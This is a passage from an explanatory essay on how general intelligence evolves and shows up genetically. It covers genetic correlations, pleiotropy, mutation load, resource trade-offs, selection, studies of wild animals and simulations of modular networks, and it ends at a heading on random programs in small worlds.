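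The correlation between abilities within a species can differ from the correlation across species because the two have different causes. Individuals of the same species differ in their recent mutations, health, upbringing and age. Species differ because of changes that accumulated over millions of years, such as larger brains or adaptation to a particular diet. A lineage whose brain grew for any reason might improve at many tasks together, even if its members differed from one another mostly in narrow skills.

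Shared ancestry creates a further problem at the species level. Suppose ten kinds of ape outperform ten kinds of monkey on two tasks. One change in the common ancestor of the apes could explain the whole difference, so the 20 species can't be treated as 20 independent observations. Researchers can allow for this by including the family tree in the analysis. Differences in how well a task suits each species are harder to allow for. Animals with nimble hands may score well on every task that requires them to handle an apparatus.

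Even a real *G* wouldn't show that selection favoured general ability. Scott-Phillips and Barton (2017) raised this objection in a commentary on *The evolution of general intelligence*, a review by Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik. They regard general intelligence as a statistical abstraction and say we can't infer from it how cognition evolved. Their objection also applies to Fernandes and colleagues' conclusion, since selection for several separate abilities in the same lineages would produce a *G* too.

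## How inheritance and selection make abilities correlate or trade off

Selection acts only on the part of an ability that offspring inherit. Geneticists call the correlation between the inherited parts of two abilities the *genetic correlation*, $r_G$. It contributes to the correlation between the scores themselves as follows:

$$r = h_1h_2\,r_G + e_1e_2\,r_E$$

Here $h_1^2$ and $h_2^2$ are the heritabilities of the two tasks, $e_1^2$ and $e_2^2$ are the remaining shares of variance, and $r_E$ is the correlation between the parts that offspring don't inherit. If both heritabilities are 0.5, a genetic correlation $r_G$ of 0.6 and a non-genetic correlation $r_E$ of 0.2 give an observed correlation of 0.3 + 0.1, or 0.4. Measurement noise lowers the heritabilities but doesn't change $r_G$, so scores on noisy tests can correlate weakly even when the genetic correlation is strong.

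### Genes that affect several tasks

The most obvious source of a genetic correlation is *pleiotropy*, in which one gene affects several traits. Suppose that 100 genes affect a memory task and 100 affect a maze task, and that 60 of them are the same genes. Each task then has 40 private genes. Every gene comes in two versions and adds the same variance, $v$, to any task it affects, so each task has a genetic variance of $100v$. If the version of a shared gene that helps on one task always helps on the other, the 60 shared genes give a covariance of $60v$, and

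$$r_G = \frac{60v}{100v} = 0.6$$

If the directions are random instead, the effects of the shared genes cancel on average and the expected correlation is 0, though for any particular set of 60 genes it would typically be about 0.08 above or below that. If 45 genes affect both tasks in the same direction and 15 affect them in opposite directions, the correlation is 0.3.

This matters for a dispute about whether *g* needs its own evolutionary explanation. Burkart and colleagues described general intelligence as a major evolutionary puzzle. The cognitive scientist Franck Ramus replied in a 2017 commentary, *General intelligence is an emerging property, not an evolutionary puzzle*, that there is nothing extra to explain. He argued that selection could have favoured memory, spatial skill and other abilities separately, each for its own benefits. Many of the genes that help build one part of the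 brain also help build others, which is a form of pleiotropy. Differences in those genes would make the abilities correlate positively, so a factor analysis would find *g* even if selection had never favoured general ability itself.

Ramus makes a good case against the idea that a general factor must be an adaptation. But pleiotropy alone isn't quite enough to produce one, as the 60 shared genes show. Most of the shared genes must also push different abilities in the same direction. Ramus's argument doesn't explain why they would, and neither does Thomson's sampling theory, which it resembles, with genes in place of his bonds.

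### Linkage and assortative mating

Abilities can have a genetic correlation even if no gene affects more than one of them. Genes that lie close together on a chromosome usually pass to offspring together, a pattern called *linkage*. If a gene variant that helps memory lies beside one that helps in mazes, offspring tend to inherit both or neither. Recombination gradually breaks up such pairs. If it separates two genes in 1% of offspring, the association between them halves in about 69 generations. For genes on different chromosomes, the association halves every generation.

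Linkage can join a helpful gene variant to a harmful one as easily as to another helpful one, so it shouldn't favour positive correlations across the whole genome. But it makes individual cases of pleiotropy hard to prove, because a stretch of DNA associated with scores on two tests may contain a separate gene for each.

*Assortative mating*, in which partners resemble each other more than they would by chance, has a more consistent effect. If people with good verbal ability tend to have children with people who have good spatial ability, the children tend to inherit both. If the inherited part of either partner's verbal ability correlates at 0.2 with the inherited part of the other's spatial ability, a genetic correlation between the two abilities that starts at zero reaches 0.10 after one generation and 0.15 after two, and approaches 0.20. The correlation would halve every generation if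 people began choosing partners at random.

Choosing partners for education or general cleverness would produce positive correlations among many abilities. Studies of DNA can mistake these correlations for pleiotropy, because helpful variants for different abilities end up in the same people. The genetic algorithm with 100 robots has no assortative mating, because the program pairs the copied genomes at random. It still has linkage, because the program swaps whole stretches of numbers and so tends to keep neighbouring ones together.

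### Genetic correlations between human abilities

Twin studies estimate genetic correlations by comparing one twin's score on one test with the other twin's score on a different test. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people. Suppose one twin's vocabulary correlates with the other's reasoning at 0.35 in identical pairs and at 0.20 in fraternal pairs. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, doubling the difference gives the part of the correlation that comes from genes, 0.30. If vocabulary and reasoning each have a heritability of 0.5, the genetic correlation is 0.30/0.5, or 0.6.

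Procopio, Keser and colleagues (2025) report in *The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* that cognitive tests correlate with each other at about 0.30 on average, but their genetic correlations are typically above 0.60.

Genome-wide association studies can be used to estimate genetic correlations without twins. They record common single-letter differences in DNA across large numbers of people and estimate how strongly each is associated with test scores. If the variants associated with higher scores on one test also tend to be associated with higher scores on another, the tests have a positive genetic correlation. *Genomic structural equation modelling* then fits factor models to these genetic correlations, much as psychologists fit them to correlations between test scores.

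de la Fuente, Davies and colleagues (2021), in *A general dimension of genetic sharing across diverse cognitive traits*, used this method on seven short tests from the UK Biobank, a health study of middle-aged and older British volunteers. Between 11,263 and 331,679 people took each test. The genetic correlations were all positive and averaged 0.53, and a genetic general factor explained 58% of the genetic variance. Four different tests in a smaller Scottish sample had a similar average genetic correlation of 0.52.

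The ordinary correlations between the seven tests averaged only 0.23. Noise in the tests probably explains a good part of the gap between these and the genetic correlations, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that genes have much more general effects than upbringing and experience do. Procopio and colleagues note that the Biobank tests have fairly low reliability, and if it were 0.5, correcting for it would raise 0.23 to 0.46. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, which also used Biobank data, *g* explained 38.9% of the variance in four tests. If that *g* is a first principal component, the tests correlate at no more than 0.19 on average, about the same as the average for other animals.

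The general factor's share of genetic variance varied widely between tests. It was 95% for a test in which people alternate between numbers and letters in order, and 9% for reaction time. One stretch of DNA on chromosome 3 was associated mainly with the four tests that require more complex thinking, and hardly at all with speed or memory. A variant in *APOE*, a gene related to the risk of Alzheimer's disease, followed the pattern expected for *g* on every test except verbal and numerical reasoning. Scores on that test differ little with age in the Biobank, so *APOE* may have produced the pattern by affecting how people's minds age.

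A single genetic factor fitted those seven tests well, but it has fitted larger batteries less well. *Genomic insights into the shared and distinct genetic architecture of cognitive function* (Wootton, Shadrin and colleagues, 2024) analysed 12 measures from the Biobank. Every genetic correlation was positive, with an average of 0.49. But a model with one factor scored only 0.71 on a fit index with a maximum of 1, while a model with three correlated factors scored 0.96. The three factors were visuospatial processing, verbal and analytic reasoning, and reaction time, and their correlations with one another were 0.65, 0.37 and 0.29. The genetic data therefore seem to have a hierarchy like the one in ordinary test scores.

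Procopio and colleagues combined the seven Biobank tests with five reading and language tests, taken mostly by children. The average genetic correlation was 0.45, and a single factor explained 47% of the genetic variance but fitted the data poorly. The language tests correlated at 0.84 with one another but at only 0.32 with the Biobank tests. Different people of different ages took the two groups of tests, so it is hard to say how much of that difference is due to the tests' content.

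Removing the general factor from each test lowered the average genetic correlation to −0.07. Taking out what the tests share must leave an average near zero, whatever made them share it, so the result isn't evidence that *g* is a single cause.

Some pairs of tests had strongly negative genetic correlations once *g* was held constant, and Procopio and colleagues suggest that many variants may affect those pairs in opposite directions when *g* is removed. Such variants would create genetic trade-offs, improving performance on one task while lowering it on another. But for verbal and numerical reasoning and the number-and-letter test, the reported remaining correlation of −0.62 is much stronger than the other figures imply. The two tests' loadings of 0.92 and 0.84 predict a genetic correlation of 0.77, and the observed value was 0.75, which implies a remaining correlation of about −0.1. The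 strongly negative values may be due in large part to how the analysis estimated and removed *g*.

Several newer studies extend this work without changing the picture much:

- *Genome-wide association study of positive and negative affect reveals shared genetic architecture* (2026) compared tests from another cohort, Lifelines, with a large study of general cognitive ability. The genetic correlations were 0.66 for executive function, 0.54 for visual learning and memory, and 0.53 for working memory. For reaction time it was −0.39, where a lower time is better.
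- *Crystallized and fluid cognitive abilities have different genetic associations with neuropsychiatric disorders* (2025) separated genetic influences on reasoning, knowledge and reaction time from non-cognitive influences on education.
- *A genetic common factor underlying self-reported math ability* (2025) modelled a quantitative factor alongside *g*. It fixed the relations between its factors in advance, so it can't show how separate they really are.
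- Chen, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate genome-wide analysis reveals shared genetic architecture and brain structural correlates*, fitted one factor to six traits, but they counted years of education as one of the cognitive traits. Education also depends on much else.

Specific abilities have substantial genetic variance that they don't share with *g*. In Procopio and colleagues' data, common variants explained an average of 16% of the variance in each test before *g* was removed and 13% after. PsyPost describes a meta-analysis in *Intelligence* which found that specific abilities are as heritable as general intelligence.

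None of this settles whether genes affect test scores through a real general ability. Woodley of Menie, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and Fuerst (2025) investigated this with polygenic scores in *Evidence that Phenotypic g is Both Formative and Reflective*. A polygenic score adds up the estimated effects of many genetic variants in one person. In four data sets, the best model had some genetic effects reaching the tests through *g* and others reaching *g* through the tests. Between 31% and 81% of the effects went through *g*. That range is too wide to be very informative, and the percentages are meaningful only if the models have the direction of causation right. De la Fuente and colleagues are more cautious, and say they can't tell from their genetic correlations alone why the positive manifold exists.

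### Harmful mutations as a shared cause

The genetic correlations are positive, so unless they come mostly from assortative mating, the variants that affect several abilities must mostly raise them together or lower them together. One possible reason is *mutation load*, the number and total effect of the slightly harmful mutations that an individual carries. A random change to something that works is much more likely to damage it than to improve it, so a mutation that affects two abilities will usually harm both. In the example with 60 shared genes, all 60 would then affect both abilities in the same direction, and the correlation would be 0.6.

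People would differ by chance in how many harmful mutations they carry. If the average person carried 400 mutations that slightly reduced cognitive ability, and each occurred independently of the others, the standard deviation would be about 20. Recombination gives some children fewer harmful mutations than either parent and others more, and selection favours those with fewer. Selection therefore keeps the number from growing indefinitely, even though new mutations arise in every generation.

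The mutation-load explanation predicts that intelligence should correlate with good health, since many mutations that impair the brain should impair other organs too. Slate Star Codex's *Myers’ Race Car Versus The General Fitness Factor*, a blog post whose author labels it speculation, contrasts this with the idea that anything that raises intelligence must make some other trait worse, just as a car built only for speed would be unsafe and uncomfortable. Intelligent people tend to live longer and to be taller and fitter. Someone with an IQ of 115 is about 20% more likely to reach the age of 76 than someone with an IQ of 100. The evidence is mixed, according to the post, on bodily symmetry, which biologists often treat as a sign of healthy development.

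Some genetic evidence also fits. De la Fuente and colleagues found a genetic correlation of 0.26 between *g* and longevity. *Transcriptome-wide and stratified genomic structural equation modeling identify neurobiological pathways* (2022) found that genetic effects on *g* are concentrated in sets of genes that are active in nerve cells and rarely carry disabling mutations. Selection presumably removes those mutations because they are so harmful.

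But there are good reasons to doubt that load explains most of the shared variation. The genome-wide correlations come mainly from common variants, whereas selection should keep clearly harmful mutations rare. The Slate Star Codex post mentions a variant with an effect of about 0.3 IQ points. Roughly 20% of both Europeans and Japanese have two copies of the same version, which would make up about 45% of all copies of the gene if mating were random. A version that common is very unlikely to be a recent harmful mutation, although selection against such a small effect might be too weak to matter.

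*Distinguishing specific from broad genetic associations between external correlates and common factors* (2025) tested whether outside traits, including lifespan, relate to seven cognitive tests as they would if the relation ran through a general genetic factor. Lifespan didn't, so it seems to have more specific connections with some of the tests. Reaction time is also a problem for the idea that harmful mutations impair the whole nervous system. Such mutations should slow simple reactions too, but only 9% of the genetic variance in reaction time belongs to the general factor. Noise can't explain this low figure, because the 9% is a share of the genetic variance alone.

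Rare harmful mutations could still matter a good deal, because common variants account for less than half of the heritability that twin studies find, and rare mutations may make up part of the difference. Nobody can say how much of the human positive manifold comes from mutation load until studies measure how these mutations affect scores on many different tests.

### Acquiring resources and dividing them

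Abilities can correlate positively even when they compete directly. The biologists Arie van Noordwijk and Gerdien de Jong showed how in 1986, with a model of animals that divide limited resources between two traits. Applied to tasks, an individual acquires an amount $A$ of some resource, such as energy for growing brain tissue. It puts a fraction $B$ into the first task and the rest into the second:

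$$T_1 = AB, \qquad T_2 = A(1-B)$$

When an individual divides a limited resource between two tasks, giving more to one leaves less for the other. Across individuals, the sign of the correlation between the tasks depends on whether people differ in how much of the resource they acquire or in how they divide it. If everyone splits it evenly, someone who acquires 12 units scores 6 on both tasks and someone who acquires 8 scores 4 on both, so the correlation is positive. If everyone acquires 10 units but some put 60% into the first task and others put 40%, the first group scores 6 and 4 and the second scores 4 and 6, so the correlation is negative.

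When $A$ and $B$ both vary and are independent, the covariance is

$$\mathrm{cov}(T_1,T_2) = \sigma_A^2\,\bar B(1-\bar B) - \sigma_B^2\,(\bar A^2+\sigma_A^2)$$

where bars are means and $\sigma$ is a standard deviation. The first term is the contribution of differences in acquisition, and the second is the contribution of differences in allocation. With a mean of 10 for $A$ and 0.5 for $B$, two populations come out quite differently:

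| Standard deviation of $A$ | Standard deviation of $B$ | Covariance | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.05 | 1.00 − 0.26 = +0.74 | +0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.06 − 1.00 = −0.94 | −0.88 |

The covariance changes sign roughly where acquisition and allocation vary equally in proportion to their means. In the first population, acquisition varies by 20% of its mean and allocation by 10%. If allocation varied by just under 20%, the covariance would be zero.

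Differences in how many resources animals acquire can hide trade-offs in how they allocate them. This is one reason biologists have had trouble finding trade-offs in wild animals and have mostly relied on experiments. It also means that a positive manifold doesn't show that abilities are free of competition. Differences in acquisition may also be a reason to expect positive correlations in general. David Houle argued in 1991 that more genes are likely to affect acquisition than allocation between any two traits, because so many traits help an organism acquire resources. Genetic differences in acquisition would then tend to be larger than those in allocation. This argument resembles the one from mutation load, since a mutation that makes an animal slightly less healthy probably also makes it worse at acquiring food.

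A trade-off among many tasks is harder still to detect, because even complete competition for resources makes the average correlation in a long test battery only weakly negative. Small differences in how much of those resources individuals acquire would be enough to hide it.

### What selection does to the correlation

Suppose an individual's fitness depends only on its total score on two tasks. A gene variant that raises both scores will spread until every individual has it, and one that lowers both will disappear. Either way, the gene stops varying and no longer contributes to the correlation between the scores. A variant that adds one point to the first score and takes one from the second leaves the total unchanged, so selection neither spreads nor removes it.

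In the earlier example, 45 shared genes push both tasks the same way, 15 push them in opposite ways, and each task has 40 private genes. The correlation starts at (45 − 15)/100, or 0.3. Selection works fastest on the 45, because each has twice the effect of a private gene on the total. Once they have stopped varying, the correlation is −15/55, or −0.27. When the private genes have stopped varying too, only the 15 opposing genes still vary and the correlation is −1, even though the population has become much better at both tasks.

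Selection can also lower the correlation between abilities within a generation, without any variant disappearing. If two tasks correlate at 0.5 and only the half of the population with the highest totals reproduces, the correlation among those parents is only about 0.04. It falls because an individual that did badly on one task can be in that half only if it did well on the other. Recombination partly restores the correlation in the offspring, but selection lowers it again every generation.

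Selecting for a single trait can expose a trade-off more directly. Macmillan's *Life history traits are shaped by trade-offs* reports that artificial selection for earlier flowering in the small plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* also reduced the number of seeds.

New mutations counteract this by adding variation back. If most of them are harmful, and many harm both tasks, the variation they add is positively correlated. The population approaches a balance in which selection removes harmful mutations as fast as new ones arise. The number of copies that remain is then proportional to the mutation rate divided by the strength of selection against them. Suppose that for every 60 new mutations that harm both tasks, 40 harm only the first and 40 harm only the second. Mutations that harm both tasks reduce the total twice as much, so selection removes them twice as fast, and they contribute 30 units of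 variance to each task for every 40 from mutations that harm only that task. The correlation is therefore 30/70, or 0.43, compared with 0.6 among the new mutations.

Making selection stronger doesn't change that 0.43, because it reduces both kinds of harmful mutation in the same proportion. What changes the sign is the presence of trade-offs, which selection on the total doesn't remove. Suppose they contribute a constant 10 units of variance to each task:

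| Strength of selection | Variance from mutations that harm both tasks | Variance from private mutations | Variance from trade-offs | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 40 | 10 | +0.25 |
| 2 | 15 | 20 | 10 | +0.11 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 | 10 | −0.41 |

Under weak selection, abilities should correlate positively across a population if harmful mutations tend to affect many tasks. Strong selection on total performance should lower the correlation, and make it negative if there are enough trade-offs. The model's numbers are invented, and it assumes that a gain on one task fully compensates for an equal loss on the other. If individuals needed to be good at both tasks, selection would also remove extreme trade-offs, and the correlation would stay higher.

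Genetic correlations of around 0.5 between human cognitive abilities suggest that variants that shift abilities in the same direction still far outweigh those that improve one at the expense of another. Either selection on these abilities has been weak compared with the supply of new variation, or few variants cause trade-offs. We can't tell which from the correlations, and assortative mating may also have raised them.

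The correlation also depends on population size. Variants that don't affect the total disappear only by chance, which happens faster in small populations. Halving the population would roughly halve the variance from trade-offs, and in the third row of the table the correlation would go from −0.09 to +0.11. A population of 100 robots and one of 10,000 could therefore show correlations of opposite sign, even with the same tasks, kinds of mutation and strength of selection.

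## Whether selection favours general-purpose or specialised abilities

The models of selection so far rewarded a total score over several tasks, but real animals face specific problems, such as escaping a particular predator or finding a particular food. Psychologists have disputed for decades whether selection on such problems builds one ability that works on many of them or a separate ability for each. The dispute is about how minds work, so it concerns the breadth of abilities more than the correlations between them, but both sides often invoke the positive manifold.

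### The argument from recurring problems

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argue that the mind consists largely of *modules*, mechanisms dedicated to one kind of problem. Selection builds a complex mechanism by accumulating small advantages over many generations, so it needs conditions that last that long. For our ancestors, these were particular problems, such as avoiding danger or noticing when someone took a benefit without returning it. The argument also depends on a dedicated mechanism solving its problem better than an all-purpose one would, for example because it has useful assumptions built in.

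Hardly anyone denies that selection needs persistent conditions. Critics mostly question whether only narrow problems persist.

The best-known evidence for specialised mental modules comes from a card puzzle. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and people must choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that every A has a 3 on the back. The right choices are the cards showing A and 7, because an A behind the 7 would break the rule. According to *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?*, by the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman in Scientific American, only about 10–20% of people solve this version, while more than 75% solve one with a realistic setting. Cosmides and Tooby attribute the improvement to modules for social exchange and danger.

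That result compares the average difficulty of two puzzles, so it is compatible with any correlation between them.

### General intelligence as an adaptation to novelty

People also solve problems that none of their ancestors faced. Cosmides and Tooby call this improvisational intelligence and regard it as an enigma. The psychologist Satoshi Kanazawa proposed in 2004 that general intelligence is itself a specialised mechanism for solving novel problems. If our ancestors faced new problems often enough, a different one each time, and the consequences were serious enough, selection could have favoured an ability to deal with them.

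Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, objects that the idea of selection for solving novel problems is contradictory. A novel problem by definition doesn't recur, so it can't favour the same genes generation after generation, and a problem that arises "frequently enough" to do so isn't novel. Kaufman adds that rare events usually affect few individuals and therefore exert only weak selection.

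A type of problem can recur even if no single example of it does, so the charge of contradiction seems too strong. A species might meet an unfamiliar food in every generation and never the same food twice. Selection only requires that gene variants that helped with the last novel problem tend to help with the next. Suppose a variant raises survival by 1% on the novel problems it suits and lowers it by 1% on the rest. If it suits half of all novel problems, its average effect is zero and selection doesn't spread it. If it suits 80%, its average advantage is 0.6%, which selection can act on.

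So Kanazawa's proposal works only if novel problems have something in common. Koenigshofer's own theory suggests that they might, because nearly every problem, however unfamiliar its details, involves similarity, cause and effect, and the tendency of some events to occur together. Selection could therefore have built mechanisms for categorising, inferring and drawing analogies. He counts these as specialised because each deals with one kind of relation. But if a speciality can be as broad as cause and effect, almost any ability seems to qualify, and the difference between specialised and general-purpose mechanisms is mostly a matter of wording.

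Kanazawa's theory also predicts that *g* matters only for evolutionarily unfamiliar problems. Kaufman, DeYoung and colleagues tested this in 2011 with 70 reasoning problems about arbitrary rules, physical dangers and social exchanges. More people solved the problems about dangers and exchanges, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect. But accuracy on all three kinds correlated with *g*, which contradicts Kanazawa's prediction.

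The experiment is weaker evidence about how general intelligence originated. As Kaufman points out, a trait that evolved for one purpose can later serve others. Written logic puzzles are also a new kind of task in evolutionary terms, even when they are about cheating or danger.

### Social learning as a driver

Burkart and colleagues favour what they call the cultural intelligence approach, in which young animals build up the skills they need to survive with a great deal of social input. Access to other animals' knowledge makes a general ability to learn more valuable. As an invented example, suppose a slightly larger brain lets a young animal learn 25% more skills, but the extra energy it needs and the slower growth it causes cancel out the benefit of two skills. An animal that learns alone would go from four skills to five, which is a net loss, while one that can copy experienced adults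 would go from 12 to 15, which is a net gain.

Octopuses live short lives, and most are solitary except when they mate. Yet they have some of the largest brains of any invertebrate, use tools and play. Social learning therefore can't be necessary for flexible behaviour, though it could still have been important in primates.

Burkart and colleagues accept that minds are partly specialised. They describe a mixture of *primary* modules, which develop automatically with fixed content, and *secondary* modules, which form when an individual learns something so thoroughly that it becomes automatic. Reading is an example of a secondary module in humans. A fluent reader can't look at a familiar word without recognising it, but writing is too recent for selection to have built a reading module. A specialised skill in an adult is therefore poor evidence that selection favoured a specialised mechanism.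 Secondary modules could also hide a general ability to learn. If some animals have practised finding hidden food and others have practised climbing, tests of the two skills may correlate weakly even if the animals used the same ability to learn both.

*Of mice and men, nature and nurture, and a few red herrings* (Hauser, 2017), one of 28 commentaries on the review, argues that the review sets up a false choice between modular and general minds and wrongly treats modules as inflexible. Birdsong supports Hauser's point about flexibility. Songbirds have brain circuits dedicated to imitating song, but these circuits depend on the bird hearing the right songs, and in some species birds create new songs each season.

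### Why specialised modules can produce a positive manifold

Burkart and colleagues think the studies of rodents and primates are consistent with general intelligence, but they want further tests of whether *g* in animals measures it. Arden and Zietsch hold that a positive manifold is not evidence of domain-general intelligence, an ability that works on any kind of content.

A purely modular mind could produce a positive manifold. Suppose each animal in a population has ten modules, and each test uses just one module that no other test uses. The quality of each module depends partly on its own genes and partly on the animal's overall condition, which harmful mutations, disease or poor nutrition can lower. If condition accounts for 30% of the variance in every module, every pair of tests correlates at 0.3. The tests then show a positive manifold and a single general factor, even though the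 animals have no mechanism that works on more than one kind of problem. Tests that shared modules would correlate more strongly, as in Thomson's sampling theory.

A population can have a general reasoning mechanism without showing a general factor. If the mechanism is equally good in every animal, it contributes nothing to the differences between them. If the animals' specialised skills also vary independently, their test scores won't correlate.

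In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett, Scott-Phillips, Barton and colleagues (2017) accuse Burkart and colleagues of confusing how specialised a cognitive process is with how performance varies. Kovacs and Conway (2017), who also don't regard the general factor as a cause, say in *The evolution of fluid intelligence meets formative g* that the argument in Burkart and colleagues' review is really about fluid intelligence, the ability to solve complex and novel problems.

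A positive manifold may be weak evidence for a general mechanism, rather than none. It is very likely if a general mechanism exists and varies, and somewhat less likely if there are only modules, since their quality might vary independently. But the two probabilities are probably close. For example, if 95% of species with a general mechanism and 80% of species with only modules showed a positive manifold, finding one would raise the probability of a general mechanism from 50% to only about 54%.

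The critics' point also removes much of the apparent conflict between modules and *g*. Evolutionary psychologists have mostly studied mechanisms that nearly everyone has, and have tended to treat individual differences, which *g* summarises, as random noise.

### Survival and breeding in the wild

Field studies can address selection more directly, by testing wild animals and recording which survive or breed. For *Cognitive performance is linked to survival in free-living African striped mice*, Rochais, Schradin and Pillay tested 143 mice in a South African semi-desert and recorded how long each survived between January and mid-July, a period that begins with the dry season. In the tests, the mice could watch a moving spot of light, pull lids off wells of food, push through a door to get back to their nest, learn which of two doors was unlocked, learn that the other door was now the unlocked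 one, and go around a transparent wall.

No two tasks correlated significantly in the mice. The first component explained 20.4% of the variance, so the average correlation was below 0.05. Mice that were better at escaping through the door or getting around the wall survived longer, as did males that were better at the reversed rule. Mice that opened more lids died sooner. The score on the first component didn't predict survival, and the paper concludes that selection acts on specific cognitive traits.

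This is weaker evidence than it looks. The first component mostly reflected lid opening, so the study had no real measure of general ability to compare with the specific ones. Lid opening may have measured boldness or hunger, and a mouse that takes risks for food is more likely to meet a predator. The survival analysis tested 24 relationships, and four were significant, with p-values between 0.033 and 0.045. Chance alone would produce about one, so some of these relationships may be real, but none of the four is convincing individually. The escape result depends on 13 mice, because the other 122 all got the best possible score, and the analysis of the transparent wall included only 31 mice.

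Soravia, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *General cognitive performance declines with female age*, found a general factor in 38 wild southern pied babblers, birds that breed in groups in the Kalahari. The birds had to learn which shade of a colour marked food, then learn the reverse, and also reach around a transparent barrier. One component explained 59.5% of the variance. But the general score mostly reflects colour learning, because the two colour tasks used the same apparatus and correlated at 0.65, while the barrier task's correlations with them were only 0.14 and 0.29, neither significant.

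Among the 19 dominant birds with breeding records, those with higher scores produced fewer fledglings (young that leave the nest). A score one standard deviation higher was associated with about 16% fewer fledglings per year (confidence interval 3% to 29%). Soravia and colleagues suggest that birds that use more energy for breeding have less left to maintain their brains.

Age is a plausible alternative explanation. Older females had lower scores and tended to produce more fledglings, and no model of breeding success included both age and the general score. Many of the breeding records also date from years before the tests, so breeding might have lowered the scores instead of the scores affecting breeding. And the scores didn't predict how many young survived to independence or to the age of one, which are better measures of fitness than the number that left the nest. (The analysis of survival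 to one year lacked the two highest-scoring females.)

Results from other species also conflict. Soravia and colleagues cite magpies in which better general performance went with greater reproductive success, fruit flies in which faster learners lived shorter lives, and pheasants in which better reversal learning went with lower survival, the opposite of the result in male striped mice. Some of these differences are probably real, because learning has drawbacks and its benefits depend on the environment. But a healthy animal may both do well on tests and live longer, even if the abilities tested don't help it survive. To show selection on general ability, a study would need to find that a general score predicts fitness better than scores on separate tasks do, and that offspring inherit the differences. Neither the mouse study nor the babbler study measured inheritance.

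### Simulations in which modules evolved

Simulations avoid many of these problems because the experimenter sets the rules of selection. In this research, a module is a cluster of parts with many connections to one another and few to the rest of the network. Modules are defined by their wiring, but a module often handles one part of a problem.

Evolved networks usually aren't modular. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that non-modular solutions are far more numerous and usually perform slightly better. Even if a simulation starts with a modular network, its modules can be connected in so many ways that at least one connection will almost always raise fitness.

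In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon obtained modular networks by repeatedly changing the goal. They evolved networks to solve logic problems and to recognise patterns on a simulated eye with eight pixels. Successive goals combined the same sub-goals in different ways. For example, a network might first have to report whether there were objects on both the left and the right, and later whether there was one on either side. The networks evolved a module for each sub-goal, and when the goal changed, the connections between the modules quickly evolved to suit it. Networks that evolved with a constant goal were not modular and adapted more slowly to new goals.

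Later work has given this idea mixed support. *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* looked for the same effect in nature and found that bacteria whose environments change more often have more modular metabolisms. But *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* points out that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and fails in some types of network. It is also unclear how often natural environments change in a way that keeps the same sub-goals.

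Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, evolved modular networks without changing the goal. They used the same eight-pixel eye, and networks had to detect whether each of the 256 possible patterns had an object on both sides. In one set of populations, selection favoured only correct answers. In the other, it also favoured shorter connections, though connection length counted only a quarter of the time. They ran each version 50 times, with populations of 1,000 networks evolving for 25,000 generations.

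They measured modularity with a standard quantity, *Q*, the share of connections that fall inside modules minus the share expected by chance. If a network divides into two equal halves and 90% of its connections join nodes in the same half, *Q* is 0.9 − 0.5, or 0.4.

| Median result | Correct answers only | With a cost on connections |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity (*Q*) | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of answers correct | 98% | 100% |
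| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

The left and right inputs ended up in separate modules in 56% of the runs with a connection cost, and in none of the others. Clune and colleagues then searched for the best network at every combination of connection cost and modularity. Perfect networks existed at all levels of modularity, which explains why selection for correct answers alone didn't favour modules. But the perfect networks with the lowest connection cost were modular. Making mutations remove connections more often than they added them didn't have the same effect as a connection cost.

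Connection costs seem to explain modularity more widely than changing goals do, because every nervous system has to grow and power its wiring. Combining the two gave the highest modularity. *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues, 2015) reports further simulations in which a connection cost also caused networks to evolve a hierarchy of modules. Hierarchy sped up adaptation even after the researchers controlled for modularity.

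Other simulations used networks of genes that switch one another on and off. In *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, modules evolved when a network had to produce a new pattern of gene activity while keeping an old one. *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that this effect was larger in networks with fewer connections, which fits the results on penalties for connections. But having several goals is not enough to produce modules. In *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target pattern alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and modularity didn't increase under any settings tested.

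### How modules change the effect of a mutation

Modular networks adapt faster partly because a mutation's effects tend to stay within one module, as Clune and colleagues note. This also changes how abilities correlate. Consider two invented networks with 100 connections each, and suppose that a mutation to any connection equally harms every subproblem that uses it:

| | Tangled network | Modular network |
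|---|---|---|
| Connections that serve both sides | 80 | 10 |
| Connections that serve only the left | 10 | 45 |
| Connections that serve only the right | 10 | 45 |
| Average number of subproblems one mutation harms | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Correlation between left and right performance | 80/90 = 0.89 | 10/55 = 0.18 |

Modularity reduces pleiotropy, which weakens the correlation that harmful mutations create between abilities. It also reduces trade-offs, since a mutation that improves one side of a modular network rarely disturbs the other. Modules should therefore bring correlations closer to zero, whether they would otherwise be positive or negative. The published experiments don't test this, because they compared the best network from each run rather than the members of one population.

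The calculation also depends on what counts as a task, because modularity lowers the correlation between tasks that use different modules much more than between tasks that share them. Suppose one task for a modular network is to report whether there are objects on both sides, and another is to report whether there is an object on either side. Both tasks need the left and right modules, so a mutation that damages either module would usually harm performance on both. Performance on the two tasks could then correlate almost as strongly as in a non-modular network.

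## What has been measured in populations of simple artificial agents

The papers on the modularity simulations don't report how abilities correlate within a population, but José Hernández-Orallo has measured this in two populations of simple artificial agents. One consisted of randomly generated programs and the other of game-playing programs that people had written. Neither population evolved, because no agent inherited anything from another and there was no selection over generations.

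### Random programs in very small worlds

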